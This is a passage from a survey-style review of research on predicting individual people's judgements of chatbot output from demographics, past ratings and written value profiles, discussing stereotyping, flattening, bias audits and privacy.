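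The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict each rater's label. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a number identifying the rater, or both. The researchers trained each version 30 times from different random starting points to tell small differences from chance. They measured performance with macro-averaged F1, which scores each label separately and gives all labels equal weight, so a model can't do well by always predicting the most common one.

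In the new-item test, the demographic attributes improved predictions on all five tasks. The identifying number improved them far more, and adding the attributes to the number made no substantial difference. In the new-rater test, neither helped noticeably. An identifying number can't help with new people, but the attributes could have. This was also a fairly easy version of the test, since the training data could include other people's ratings of the same texts.

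Knowing someone's age and race helps with familiar raters but not with new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that this was because the model used rare combinations of attributes to identify individual raters. If only one rater is an Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, the model can learn that this rater is strict without learning anything about Asian men or people in their sixties. Such cases are common in data of this size. Two genders, eight age bands, three racial groups and three levels of education already make 144 combinations, and the offensiveness task had only 262 raters.

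Researchers compared raters whose combination of demographic attributes nobody else shared with raters who had the most common combinations. Adding the attributes improved predictions most for the unique raters and gave no consistent gain for the others. A model that had learned how groups differ should have done at least as well on the common combinations, because it had seen more people with them.

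The study is limited by its model, which is small and now old, although a smaller check with Mistral 7B gave similar results. The four attributes also leave out religion and politics, which are probably more closely related to people's values than age or education.

### Real group differences and poor individual predictions

Groups can still judge the same conversation differently. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a DICES conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Nine of the 25 White raters (36%) called this unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%). Knowing a rater's race improves prediction here. Guessing "unsafe" for the Black raters and "not unsafe" for the White ones is right for 32 of the 48 people, while guessing "unsafe" for everyone,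 the best single guess, is right for 25.

Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, and most differences between groups are smaller. Suppose that 35% of one group and 45% of an equally large group call a response unsafe. With 1,000 raters in each group, the margin of error on this 10-point gap would be about 4 points, so researchers could be confident that the gap was real. But most people in both groups call the response safe, so the best guess for every rater is "safe", and knowing a rater's group leaves accuracy at 60%. A model given each rater's group can predict a 35% or 45% chance of "unsafe" instead of 40% for everyone, but this lowers its log loss only from 0.673 to 0.668, a gain of about 0.005 nats of usable information.

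Actual rating data look much like this example. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variation among raters of the same text each attribute explained in DICES and two datasets of offensiveness ratings, D3CODE and POPQUORN (the source of the offensiveness and politeness data above). No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation, and the highest figure in DICES was 1.7%, compared with 1% in the 35% and 45% example.

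They also found that pairs of raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. For two groups of equal size, this difference is the square of the gap between the shares of each group that gave a particular answer. A 10-point gap therefore produces a 1-point difference, and a 3.1-point difference requires a gap of about 18 points.

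Judgements of chatbot responses also differ both between and within demographic groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men found the responses less toxic than women did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than White participants did. But agreement on toxicity within each group was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44.

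### When attributes help more

Some researchers have found larger benefits. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) used the same toxicity ratings as Gordon and colleagues' *Jury Learning* and described each rater to the model in a sentence or two. Adding demographics to the text reduced the mean absolute error from 0.88 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 4, close to the 0.81 of Gordon and colleagues' group-only version. The error fell to 0.69 when the description also covered the rater's experiences and opinions of online content. Including an identifying number for each rater raised the error to 0.92, the opposite of what Orlikowski and colleagues found.

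The descriptions may have helped partly by identifying individual raters. Fleisig and colleagues split their data by comment, so raters in the test set were generally in the training set too. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers matched more than one person.

However, the researchers had assigned the numbers to these same sets of answers, so a number identified a person as well as a description did. If the model had used the descriptions only to identify people, the numbers should have helped just as much. Still, the model may have been bad at using numbers, since *Jury Learning* reached an error of 0.61 on the same data with a learned vector for each rater. Training noise could also matter, because models given only the rater's gender or education had an error of 1.0, worse than with no information.

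A new-rater test, which keeps the test raters out of training, avoids this ambiguity. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, ran one on a hate speech dataset with 11,143 raters and kept the test comments out of training too. They measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a random "hateful" judgement higher than a random "not hateful" one (50% is guessing). Across several trained models, adding demographics changed AUC by between −0.1 and +0.6 percentage points.

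On POPQUORN, where Cai and Zafarani held out only the comments, the change ranged from −0.2 to +7.5 points. They attribute the larger gains to the small number of training comments and the large share of disputed ones. The model may also have used the demographic information to identify individual raters, since every rater in the test also appeared in the training data.

They also used 1,400 random divisions of the hate speech data to look for conditions in which demographic information helps more. The gains tended to be larger when raters mostly agreed on the training comments but disagreed on the test comments, when there was more training data, and when the test raters' combinations of attributes had appeared in training. In one favourable case, adding demographics raised AUC from 64.7% to 66.0%. AUC fell to 64.5% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among raters, which suggests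 that the model had learned real differences between groups.

The subject of the text matters too. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which demographic effects were strongest when the content concerned the rater's own group, for instance when LGBTQ raters judged homophobic comments. The lynching conversation fits this pattern. Fleisig and colleagues built a system that predicts whom a text targets and then how members of that group would rate it. For raters in the targeted group, descriptions reduced the error by 18%, from 0.89 to 0.73. This gain is useful but smaller than the 22% for raters in general, perhaps because the model had less data on the targeted groups.

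An attribute also helps more when it is closely related to the question. Party affiliation predicts opinions on partisan issues, since people choose a party partly for its positions. The most useful single item for Fleisig and colleagues was whether the rater thought toxic posts were a problem, which is an opinion rather than a demographic attribute.

### Demographic prompting with newer models

Larger and more recent models have not made demographic prompting much better at predicting individuals. Wang and colleagues prompted nine models with up to 122 billion parameters, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They averaged accuracy on "offensive" and "not offensive" judgements, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored 58.7% without a demographic profile, 58.9% with one, and 58.8% when asked to reason about how the person's background might affect the judgement. None of these models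 was among the strongest available in late 2026, so a frontier model might do better, but the results show no trend in that direction.

Predictions for whole populations improved more. When the researchers averaged the predictions for all of a text's raters, the mean squared error fell from 0.191 without profiles to 0.128 with profiles and reasoning. They correctly explain that differences between individuals cancel out in an average of n people, because their variance shrinks to σ²/n, while differences between groups remain. The error was lower still when the prompted models directly estimated the share of people who would find a text offensive, at 0.065 without any demographic information and 0.050 with it.

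Adding more attributes does not reliably help either. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes on five small open models. Its main measure was a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The clearest benefits were on toxicity, where adding a rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation to Mistral's prompt raised kappa from 0.276 to 0.323. On politeness, adding the rater's race to Llama's prompt lowered kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

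Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that one to three attributes work best and that using all eight does worse. Part of this difference may be due to chance. Eight attributes form 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, so the best result among the sets of three is much more likely to be high by luck.

### Caricature and flattening

A prompted model may also exaggerate how a group differs from everyone else. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested for this on 23 models, using three of the tasks that Orlikowski and colleagues had assembled. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue text, and twelve had received further training to follow instructions. The researchers measured how far each group's average rating really differed from the average of all raters, and how far naming the group in the prompt moved the model's rating. These are the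 results for the instruction-tuned models, in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Group named in the prompt | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: model's shift | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: model's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −1.8 | −2.6 | −0.1 | +5.1 |
| Black | +5.2 | +8.0 | +2.8 | +0.3 |
| Asian | −0.3 | +1.0 | −2.7 | +2.9 |
| Men | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
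| Women | +0.3 | +3.9 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

On offensiveness, the models ordered the three racial groups correctly but exaggerated the gap between Black and White raters by about half. They also predicted that women would be more easily offended than men, but these raters showed no such difference. On politeness, the shifts had little connection with the real differences. The offensiveness errors look like caricature based on familiar stereotypes about who takes offence, while the politeness shifts look closer to noise.

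Naming a group also made the instruction-tuned models' predictions less accurate for some groups. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings members of the group chose. On offensiveness, telling the model to answer as a Black person worsened the match by the equivalent of moving about 30% of the probability one step along the scale. The match also worsened for women and for Asian raters.

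This loss of accuracy is weaker evidence of stereotyping than the table is, because even a correct adjustment for a group can make the match worse when the model's starting point is wrong. Suppose a model rates every comment 10 points higher than the average rater does, and Black raters score 5 points above that average. Without a profile, the model is 5 points too high for Black raters. If the profile raises the model's rating by the correct 5 points, the model is then 10 points too high for them.

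Flattening is the opposite fault, in which the model hides disagreement within a group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier finding that chat-tuned models put most of their probability on a single answer when told a person's demographics. In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four women rated a comment about abortion laws. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. Told to answer as a woman, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%, which left 16% for all the other answers, including that of the woman who was very offended. Four people are too few to establish what women in general think of the comment.

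Researchers have suggested several remedies for flattening. One is to use base models, which spread their probabilities more widely. In Occhipinti and colleagues' tests, profiles improved these models' match with every racial and gender group, but much of the gain had little to do with the groups. The base models had rated offensiveness too high, and most profiles lowered their ratings. Wang and colleagues found that asking a model to reason about the rater's background brought its shifts closer to each group's general tendency. But when a group departed from that tendency on a particular text, the models predicted the direction of the departure less than 4 percentage points better than chance. Orlikowski and colleagues propose learning from individuals' past ratings instead, because this preserves differences between people in the same group. It is the most direct remedy, but it requires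 ratings from each person.

### Checking whether a model serves some groups worse

Developers still need demographic information to find out whether a model performs worse for some groups, even if they never show that information to the model. *Jury Learning* found uneven errors across racial groups, which it could measure only because the raters had stated their race. Occhipinti and colleagues found that all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White raters better than Black and Asian raters when the prompt contained no profile. Someone who used such a model as a neutral stand-in for raters would introduce this bias without noticing.

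A model's behaviour also depends on who supplies its training data. Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from different groups, and those trained on women's ratings improved on toxicity by 3.4 percentage points more than those trained on men's. A developer who doesn't record who the raters are can't tell whose standards the model has learned.

A check of this kind has to separate a model's errors from disagreement within a group. In the groups where 35% and 45% call a response unsafe, a model that predicts 40% for everyone has a log loss 0.041 higher for the second group than for the first. A model that predicts the correct percentage for each group has almost the same gap, because the second group is more evenly divided and therefore harder to predict. The faulty model can be identified by comparing predicted and actual shares instead of log losses, since its prediction is 5 points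 too high for the first group and 5 points too low for the second.

Such checks often need only broad groups rather than detailed profiles of each rater. Developers can store group membership separately from the ratings, which makes it harder to identify people from unusual combinations of attributes. For small groups, the measured shares are too imprecise to reveal a 5-point error on a single response. Developers can average the errors over many responses, but this may hide opposite errors on different subjects. Solving this requires recruiting more people from those groups.

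## Describing a person's values in words or scores

A value profile is a short text that describes what a person cares about, for example "tolerates swearing but objects to stereotypes". The person can read and correct it, unlike a vector of numbers learned to predict their judgements. Demographic attributes are also easy to read, but they carry little information about individuals. Sorensen and colleagues developed a way to write value profiles from a person's ratings and to measure how much the profiles improve predictions. Other researchers describe a person by scores on a fixed list of values taken from psychology.

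### From ratings to a profile and back

Sorensen and colleagues randomly split each rater's judgements into two parts. One language model, the encoder, reads the first part and writes a profile of the rater that would explain those judgements. A second language model, the decoder, receives the profile and an item from the other part, and gives a probability for each possible rating. The decoder does not see the ratings behind the profile, so the profile is its only information about the rater.

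Suppose a rater preferred the secular reply to the grieving user and marked down three other replies that mention God. The encoder might output "prefers practical, non-religious support". If the next item offers two wedding toasts, one with a blessing, the decoder should predict that the rater will prefer the toast without it.

The researchers trained only the decoder, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They gave the encoder written instructions instead of training it, partly to keep the profiles readable. If they had trained both models together to reduce prediction error, the encoder could have begun writing profiles in a code that the decoder could use but people couldn't understand. The encoder read anywhere from two of a rater's judgements to all but two.

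For comparison, they also trained decoders that received a person's past ratings directly, the person's demographics, or no information about the person. They measured usable information (the fall in log loss) on new raters, and repeated the test with five random splits of the raters.

### Results on new raters

The most reliable results come from four large datasets: the American opinion polls in OpinionQA, 37,000 hate speech labels from 864 people, the safety judgements in DICES-990, and the moral judgements in ValuePrism. Past ratings contained the most usable information in all four. Profiles came next and demographics last, except in OpinionQA, where demographics did better than profiles. OpinionQA's demographics included political affiliation, which strongly predicts answers to political questions. In the other datasets, demographics added little. Profiles and demographics together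 generally did better than either alone.

Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest encoder tested, kept over 70% of the usable information in the ratings they were based on. For example, if the past ratings lowered the log loss by 0.20 nats, the profile would lower it by more than 0.14. Weaker encoders wrote less useful profiles, and the two Gemma models' profiles gave no significant benefit on DICES.

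The 70% figure depends on the decoder as well as the profiles. Gemini is much more capable than the decoder, and when it writes a profile, it does some of the interpretation that the decoder would otherwise have to do from the raw ratings. A stronger decoder might extract more information from those ratings, and the same profile would then keep a smaller share of it.

One of the four datasets, ValuePrism, also contains no human raters. Each of its 4,500 "raters" is a value, right or duty, such as honesty, and its "ratings" state whether it supports or opposes an action. The encoder therefore has to identify honesty, for example, from a series of its ratings. This is a reasonable test of whether a language model can name a value from examples, but it provides no evidence about people, who hold many values at once and sometimes select the wrong rating by mistake. The evidence about people's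 values comes from the other three datasets, of which only DICES concerns chatbot output.

### A few profiles for many people

Sorensen and colleagues also tested how well a few shared profiles could replace individual ones. They drew 100 profiles at random and had the decoder predict the ratings of every item under each profile, which let them check how well each profile predicted each rater's known judgements. To form two clusters, they searched for the pair of profiles that gave the lowest total log loss when each rater was assigned to the better of the two. A new person joins the cluster whose profile best predicts the ratings that person has already given. Raters don't need to have rated any items in common, because the decoder can apply a profile to any text.

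Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information in DICES and 51% in OpinionQA. With eight clusters, predictions for these datasets were about as good as with a separate profile for each person. The hate speech labels and ValuePrism did not cluster as well, although clustering still kept at least 20% of the information. Sorensen and colleagues say this could be because disagreement in those datasets has more dimensions or because their search missed the best clusters.

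In OpinionQA, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of self-described liberals, although the encoder had no demographic information. In DICES, the clusters did not follow demographic groups. One of the two profiles mentions a "high tolerance for offensive language" and a narrow definition of toxicity, while the other mentions sensitivity to potential harm. These descriptions largely amount to "lenient" and "strict". Much the same could be learned from a rater's most frequent verdict, so part of the 60% may reflect how readily people tick "unsafe" rather than what they value.

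On all three large datasets with human raters, the clusters predicted ratings better than the best single demographic attribute with at least as many groups as there were clusters. For example, four profile clusters did better than political ideology on OpinionQA. The comparison favours the clusters, because the researchers use a person's own ratings to choose their cluster but not their demographic group. Still, it shows that a few of a person's ratings are a better basis for grouping them than any one demographic attribute.

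### Do the words drive the predictions?

A trained decoder might respond to quirks of a profile's wording instead of its meaning. To check for this, the researchers found, for each item, the two profiles out of 100 whose predictions differed most. They then showed Gemini the item, both profiles and both sets of predicted probabilities, and asked it to match each profile to its prediction. One item was a decision not to get a vaccine. One profile put the collective good above individual needs, and the other stressed personal liberty. One prediction gave "moral" a probability of 92%, and the other gave "immoral" 94%.

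Gemini matched profiles and predictions correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was lowest on PRISM, the only dataset of choices between chatbot replies. These results suggest that the decoder follows the plain meaning of the profiles. But the test used the most contrasting pairs, which are the easiest to match, and relied on a language model instead of human readers. It also did not measure whether the profiles describe people accurately.

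Sorensen and colleagues also tried to predict which items would divide raters. They had the decoder judge each item under 100 profiles from people who had not rated it, then calculated how often two of these simulated raters would agree. The results correlated with actual agreement but explained less than a fifth of its variation (R² below 0.2). Part of the problem is that each item typically had only about five real raters. If five people answer a yes-or-no question, the share of pairs that agree can only be 40%, 60% or 100%, so even perfect predictions would fit badly. The researchers conclude that the method is not yet precise enough for this purpose.

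### Predicting one survey answer from others

A person's own statements about their values are a more direct starting point than an inferred profile. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested how well such statements predict a person's other views. They took 93,279 people's answers to 253 World Values Survey questions and turned them into sentences such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 people, a language model was given up to 200 of the person's sentences and predicted their answers to 39 other questions.

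The researchers scored two versions of the task. In the easier version, they merged answers that lean the same way, such as "very secure" and "quite secure". In the harder one, the model had to pick the exact answer. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Merged answers | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4 | 27.9 |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0 | 48.7 |
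| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's answers | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| Majority among the most similar people | 73.7 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), trained on survey answers | 73.3 | 59.9 |

GPT-4o did better with the person's answers than with no information about the person, but a rule that always gave the world's most common answer did better still. Ten language models scored between about 56% and 65% on the easier version. They all date from 2024 or earlier, so current models might do better.

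The last two rows show that the 200 answers contained a good deal of information that GPT-4o did not use. The similarity rule, which uses no language model, finds the respondents who share the most answers with the person and takes a majority vote among them. Jiang and colleagues trained a much smaller model than GPT-4o on other people's answers, and it did as well as the similarity rule. Unlike GPT-4o, both methods had access to other people's answers to the test questions. The most similar people may also often live in the same country, so some of the gain could come from national differences.

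On the easier version, demographics helped GPT-4o about as much as 50 of the person's answers did (60.3% against 60.6%), and adding demographics to the answers made no significant difference. On exact answers, it did better with demographics alone than with 200 answers. This suggests that putting a long list of someone's stated values in the prompt does not guarantee good predictions. Sorensen and colleagues, who trained their decoder to use profiles, avoided this problem.

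Some subjects were also much easier than others, with the best language model reaching 81% on questions about happiness and well-being but only 59% on economic values. These results don't show how well survey answers would predict which chatbot reply a person prefers.

### A catalogue of values, rights and duties

Profile writers can use any words they like, which makes it hard to compare two people or to know whether a profile has left something out. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues started with situations rather than people and listed the considerations that could count for or against an action. These could be values (goods or ideals that people pursue), rights (claims people have against others) or duties (obligations people owe). For example, honesty counts against lying to protect a friend's feelings, and the friend's well-being counts in favour of it.

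ValuePrism is a dataset of 218,000 entries, each a value, right or duty that OpenAI's GPT-4 listed as relevant to one of 31,000 situations. The situations came from queries that members of the public had sent to Delphi, an earlier system for moral questions. GPT-4 also marked whether each entry supported the action, opposed it or could go either way. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, to produce such lists and score how relevant each entry is.

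A simple sum turns the entries into a judgement of an action a:

V(a) = Σ R(v | a) × V(v | a)

R is the relevance of a value v to the action, and V(v | a) is the direction in which the value points. Suppose honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and opposes the lie (−1), while the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and supports it (+1). Multiplying each relevance by its direction and adding the results gives −0.1, so the lie comes out as very slightly wrong. A user who does not want honesty to count can set its weight to zero, and the total becomes +0.8. This makes the link between a person's values and their judgement explicit. Because the original total is close to zero, people who weigh these two values differently will probably disagree about the lie. In one set of moral scenarios, the uncertainty in Kaleido's verdicts separated deliberately ambiguous cases from clear ones with 81% accuracy.

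GPT-4 wrote this catalogue, so Kaleido's relevance score estimates whether GPT-4 would have listed a value for a situation. The researchers use the score as a stand-in for whether people would consider the value relevant. To test this, they asked 18 people about each of 700 entries. The score's correlation with the share of people who called an entry relevant was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on the size of the model. Kaleido could therefore give a person's unusual concern a low score because GPT-4 rarely mentioned it.

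Other checks were more favourable. Three annotators all approved 91% of the entries they examined. In a study of 613 Americans from varied backgrounds, the researchers found no significant differences between groups in how far they agreed with the entries. But approval of the listed values is weak evidence that the list is complete. When annotators could add missing values, they did so only 0.35% of the time, perhaps because few were missing or because thinking of new ones takes effort. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues warn that the data may be limited to the values of majority groups.

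### Scores on Schwartz's values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed a fixed list of values that researchers can use to compare people. He defined values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. His original theory had ten, and the refined version has 19, including tradition, achievement, humility, caring and personal security. They form a circle on which neighbouring values have similar motivations and opposite values tend to conflict. The circle has four broad regions:

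- Self-transcendence covers concern for other people and for nature.
- Conservation covers tradition, conformity and security.
- Self-enhancement covers power, wealth and achievement.
- Openness to change covers independence and new experiences.

Researchers usually obtain someone's scores with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. It briefly describes 57 people by what each cares about, and respondents rate how similar each person is to themselves on a scale from 1 to 6. The score for a value is the respondent's average rating of the descriptions for that value, minus their average over all the values. Someone who averages 5.3 on tradition and 4.2 overall gets +1.1 for tradition. The subtraction corrects for a habit of rating everything high or low, so the scores describe priorities. It also removes the difference between someone who cares intensely about all 19 values and someone who cares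 mildly about all of them.

Questionnaires take time, so researchers have tried to infer the scores from what people write. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) had a language model break blog posts into short statements of what the blogger notices or wants. Another model classified whether each statement supported or opposed each value, and the researchers averaged the results across all of a blogger's statements to get that person's scores.

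Ye and colleagues compared their scores for 791 blogs with those from an established method that counts words associated with each value. The two methods should produce similar scores for the same value, but the correlations for the four broad regions were only 0.04 to 0.09. Ye and colleagues count this as support for their method because most of the correlations had the expected sign. They also argue that the word counts are crude. For example, the sentence "my goal has been to become a pilot" counts towards self-direction because it contains the word "goal". Even if the older method's flaws explain most of the disagreement, correlations this low cannot validate either method. Comparing the new scores with the bloggers' own questionnaire answers would be more informative.

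### People see different values in the same text

Scoring a text for values assumes that readers can agree on what it expresses. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 1,079 Americans to each rate how strongly 30 posts from the social media platform X expressed Schwartz's 19 values. Everyone saw universal concern and nobody saw tradition in a post that said "Not all disabilities are visible!", but they disagreed about humility, because some took the post as a reminder to be humble about judging others.

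The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.201, where 1 would mean that they put the 19 values in the same order. This measure can understate agreement. If two people each see only one value in a post and choose different ones, their correlation is slightly negative, although they agree that the other 17 are absent. Even so, the correlation was low for participants who had all completed a training exercise and passed a test on what the values mean.

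The disagreement also depended on the readers' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how important the value was to a reader predicted how strongly they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their values onto what they read.

GPT-4o's ratings agreed with individual people even less than people agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.165. Training it on posts with high agreement raised the correlation to 0.294. Adjusting the predictions to each person, using 25 extra ratings chosen to bring out differences between readers, raised it further to 0.334. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the consensus. The test used new posts, but people in the test could also appear in the training data.

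Language models also disagree with one another. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked several models to rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, from −10 to 10. Scores switched between positive and negative across models 48% of the time. The researchers then had models compare texts with each other instead, and fitted scores to the comparisons with the Plackett-Luce model, which is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula when only two texts are compared. To score a new text, a language model ranks it among texts whose scores are already known. This method reduced the switches to 29% and raised agreement with human labels on the order of two texts from 77% to 84%.

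Ranking is a clear improvement, but a 29% flip rate is still high for something meant to describe a person. The result also concerns the average reader, and if people see different values in the same text, even a more stable score cannot match all of them.

### From value scores to predictions and responses

Kim and colleagues also used their scores to predict the opinions of groups rather than individuals. They built a Schwartz-style profile for each of 22 demographic groups from 5% of the OpinionQA data, put it in the prompt, and asked a language model for the group's most likely answer to other questions. Accuracy for three models rose from 51–57% with only the group's name to 56–59% with the profile.

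With profiles, one model improved from 44.5% to 57.4% on religious groups, but two of the three models did worse on groups defined by region. The profiles also draw on the groups' actual answers, which the prompt with only a name did not include. So it is unclear whether the value scores helped because they describe values or because any summary of those answers would have helped.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used individuals' scores in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They took questionnaire results from 959 Americans, selected 152 people whose priorities differed as much as possible, and had language models answer requests for advice on situations where values conflict. They argue that values are a better basis for personalisation than past choices because values also apply to situations the person has never faced.

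Their method first selects the values that matter for the request. A classifier gives each value v a relevance r of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies this by the person's score u:

s(v) = u(v) × r(v)

Suppose a grieving user scores +1.1 for tradition, +0.8 for caring and −1.2 for achievement, and the classifier rates the relevance of these values as 0.5, 1 and 0. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 0.55, 0.8 and 0. The system prompts the language model to emphasise the two values with the highest products, here caring and tradition. It also lists up to two relevant values that the person ranks below their own average, so that the model gives those less weight.

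To evaluate the responses, another language model rated how strongly each one expressed the relevant values, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation with the person's own priorities. A further model scored how well the reasoning supported the advice, from 1 to 5. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

| What the model had to go on | Correlation with the person's priorities | Quality of reasoning |
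|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 value scores, in words | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and adapters trained for them | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographics made almost no difference. Choosing a few relevant values worked better than supplying all of them. This fits another finding from Kim and colleagues, who asked models to express five values at different strengths. The value with the strongest positive target dominated the response, and most negative targets weakened a value without reversing it.

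The results were worst for people who put power, wealth or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models' ordinary training pushes them towards caring and cautious advice, which makes other priorities harder to express. Kim and colleagues similarly found that some models hardly changed when asked to reject benevolence. A personalised system could therefore represent some people's values less faithfully than others', even if everyone's profile were accurate.

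These correlations measure whether a response expresses a person's priorities, as judged by a language model, and not whether the person would choose it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they did not aim to predict choices. When they asked 51 people to rate the values in some of the responses, people rated the targeted values at 4.62 out of 6 in responses that used selected values and 4.44 in ordinary ones. The difference was statistically significant, but small enough that many users might not notice it.

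The method also uses the same classifier for every user to decide which values a request raises. Given Epstein and colleagues' results, a devout user and an atheist may see different values at stake in the same message about a death. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge this and suggest also personalising how the method decides which values are relevant.

### The same ratings can fit different values

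A profile can predict a person's ratings well and still describe the person wrongly. If a rater chose the secular reply in five conversations where the user did not mention religion, the encoder could explain those choices by writing either "does not believe in God" or "is religious but thinks a machine should not preach to strangers", which was true of the believing rater in the first section.

If both profiles give each of these choices a probability of 0.9, the five choices together have a probability of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 under either profile, so they provide no reason to prefer one. Fifty more choices of the same kind would not help. The encoder still has to write a profile, and it will probably pick whichever explanation seems more common. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that it may guess arbitrarily when several sets of values fit the ratings.

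Only items on which the atheist's and believer's profiles make different predictions can help tell them apart, such as a Catholic user's request for a prayer. If the atheist's profile gives the religious reply a probability of 0.3 and the believer's profile gives it 0.9, a rater who chooses that reply triples the odds of the believer's profile relative to the atheist's.

The tests that Sorensen and colleagues ran do not rule out such mistakes. The researchers divided each rater's judgements at random, so the withheld items came from the same source as those used to build the profile, and both explanations would usually predict them equally well. The readability test has the same limitation, because it checks only whether predictions follow from the text, not whether the text describes the rater accurately.

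Ratings can also have causes other than values. If a DICES rater called every conversation safe without reading any of them, an encoder that writes "high tolerance for offensive language" would be describing inattention as a trait. A vector trained on the same ratings would contain the same ambiguity, but people are unlikely to read a vector as a description of the rater's character.

The ambiguity hardly matters for predicting more ratings of the same kind, but it matters a good deal if a chatbot uses the profile on new topics and addresses a believer as an atheist, or if anyone else treats the profile as a fact about the person.

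### Letting people correct or state their values

One remedy is to show people their profiles and let them edit them. The believer in the example could strike out "does not believe in God" in a few seconds, which would improve the profile more than dozens of further ratings. Sorensen and colleagues compare this process to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Here, the ratings suggest principles, and the person decides which to endorse. Sorensen and colleagues left it to future work to study how well people feel such profiles represent them.

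A profile that someone has edited may predict their ratings less well than the original. They might delete "prefers short, simple answers" because it sounds unflattering, but still choose such answers. The PRISM participants' stated priorities correlated only weakly with what they said had mattered in their choices. A developer forecasting ratings should keep whichever profile predicts them better, while a chatbot that acts on someone's behalf has good reason to follow the version that person endorses.

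Another approach is to ask people about their values from the start. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that single words such as "honesty" or "freedom" are too vague to describe a person's values. They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might consider whether it is open, which is a practical criterion, and whether it allows an intimate conversation, which reflects a value.

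In one method, a chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should respond to a particular request. If someone answers with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about a meaningful choice the person has made and what they paid attention to when making it. It then summarises the answers on a "values card", which has a title and a short list of things to attend to. "Honesty" can become several cards, such as one about admitting the limits of the evidence and another about speaking from the heart even when it is difficult.

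Participants then see pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in a given context. Each judgement adds a link from one card to another. The links form what Klingefjord and colleagues call a moral graph, which they intend as a guide for training AI systems. They avoid averaging people's values because they think it would discard the contexts that values belong to and what people learn over time.

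In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. This supports the claim that people recognise themselves in this kind of description, but it does not show that a card predicts which reply its owner would choose. The graph also favours the values that participants judge wiser, so a system trained on it could, by design, depart from many people's own first choices.

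### Inferring values without consent

Values are sensitive information, and a model can infer them from ratings that seem harmless. The OpinionQA clusters largely separated conservatives from liberals, although the encoder had no data on anyone's politics. People who rate chatbot replies for pay have not necessarily agreed to let a company infer their religion or political views from their choices. Ye and colleagues present their method's lack of a questionnaire as an advantage, but it also means that someone could measure blog authors' values without their knowledge.

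Sorensen and colleagues suggest assigning people to a few shared profiles, which would reveal less about individuals than writing a profile for each person. But the OpinionQA result shows that even membership of a broad cluster can disclose a person's politics. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest that it may be better for people to create their own profiles, for instance through an interview, because they could then decide what to disclose. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think responsible use requires informed consent that people can withdraw, whether a system obtains their values from a questionnaire or infers them from behaviour.

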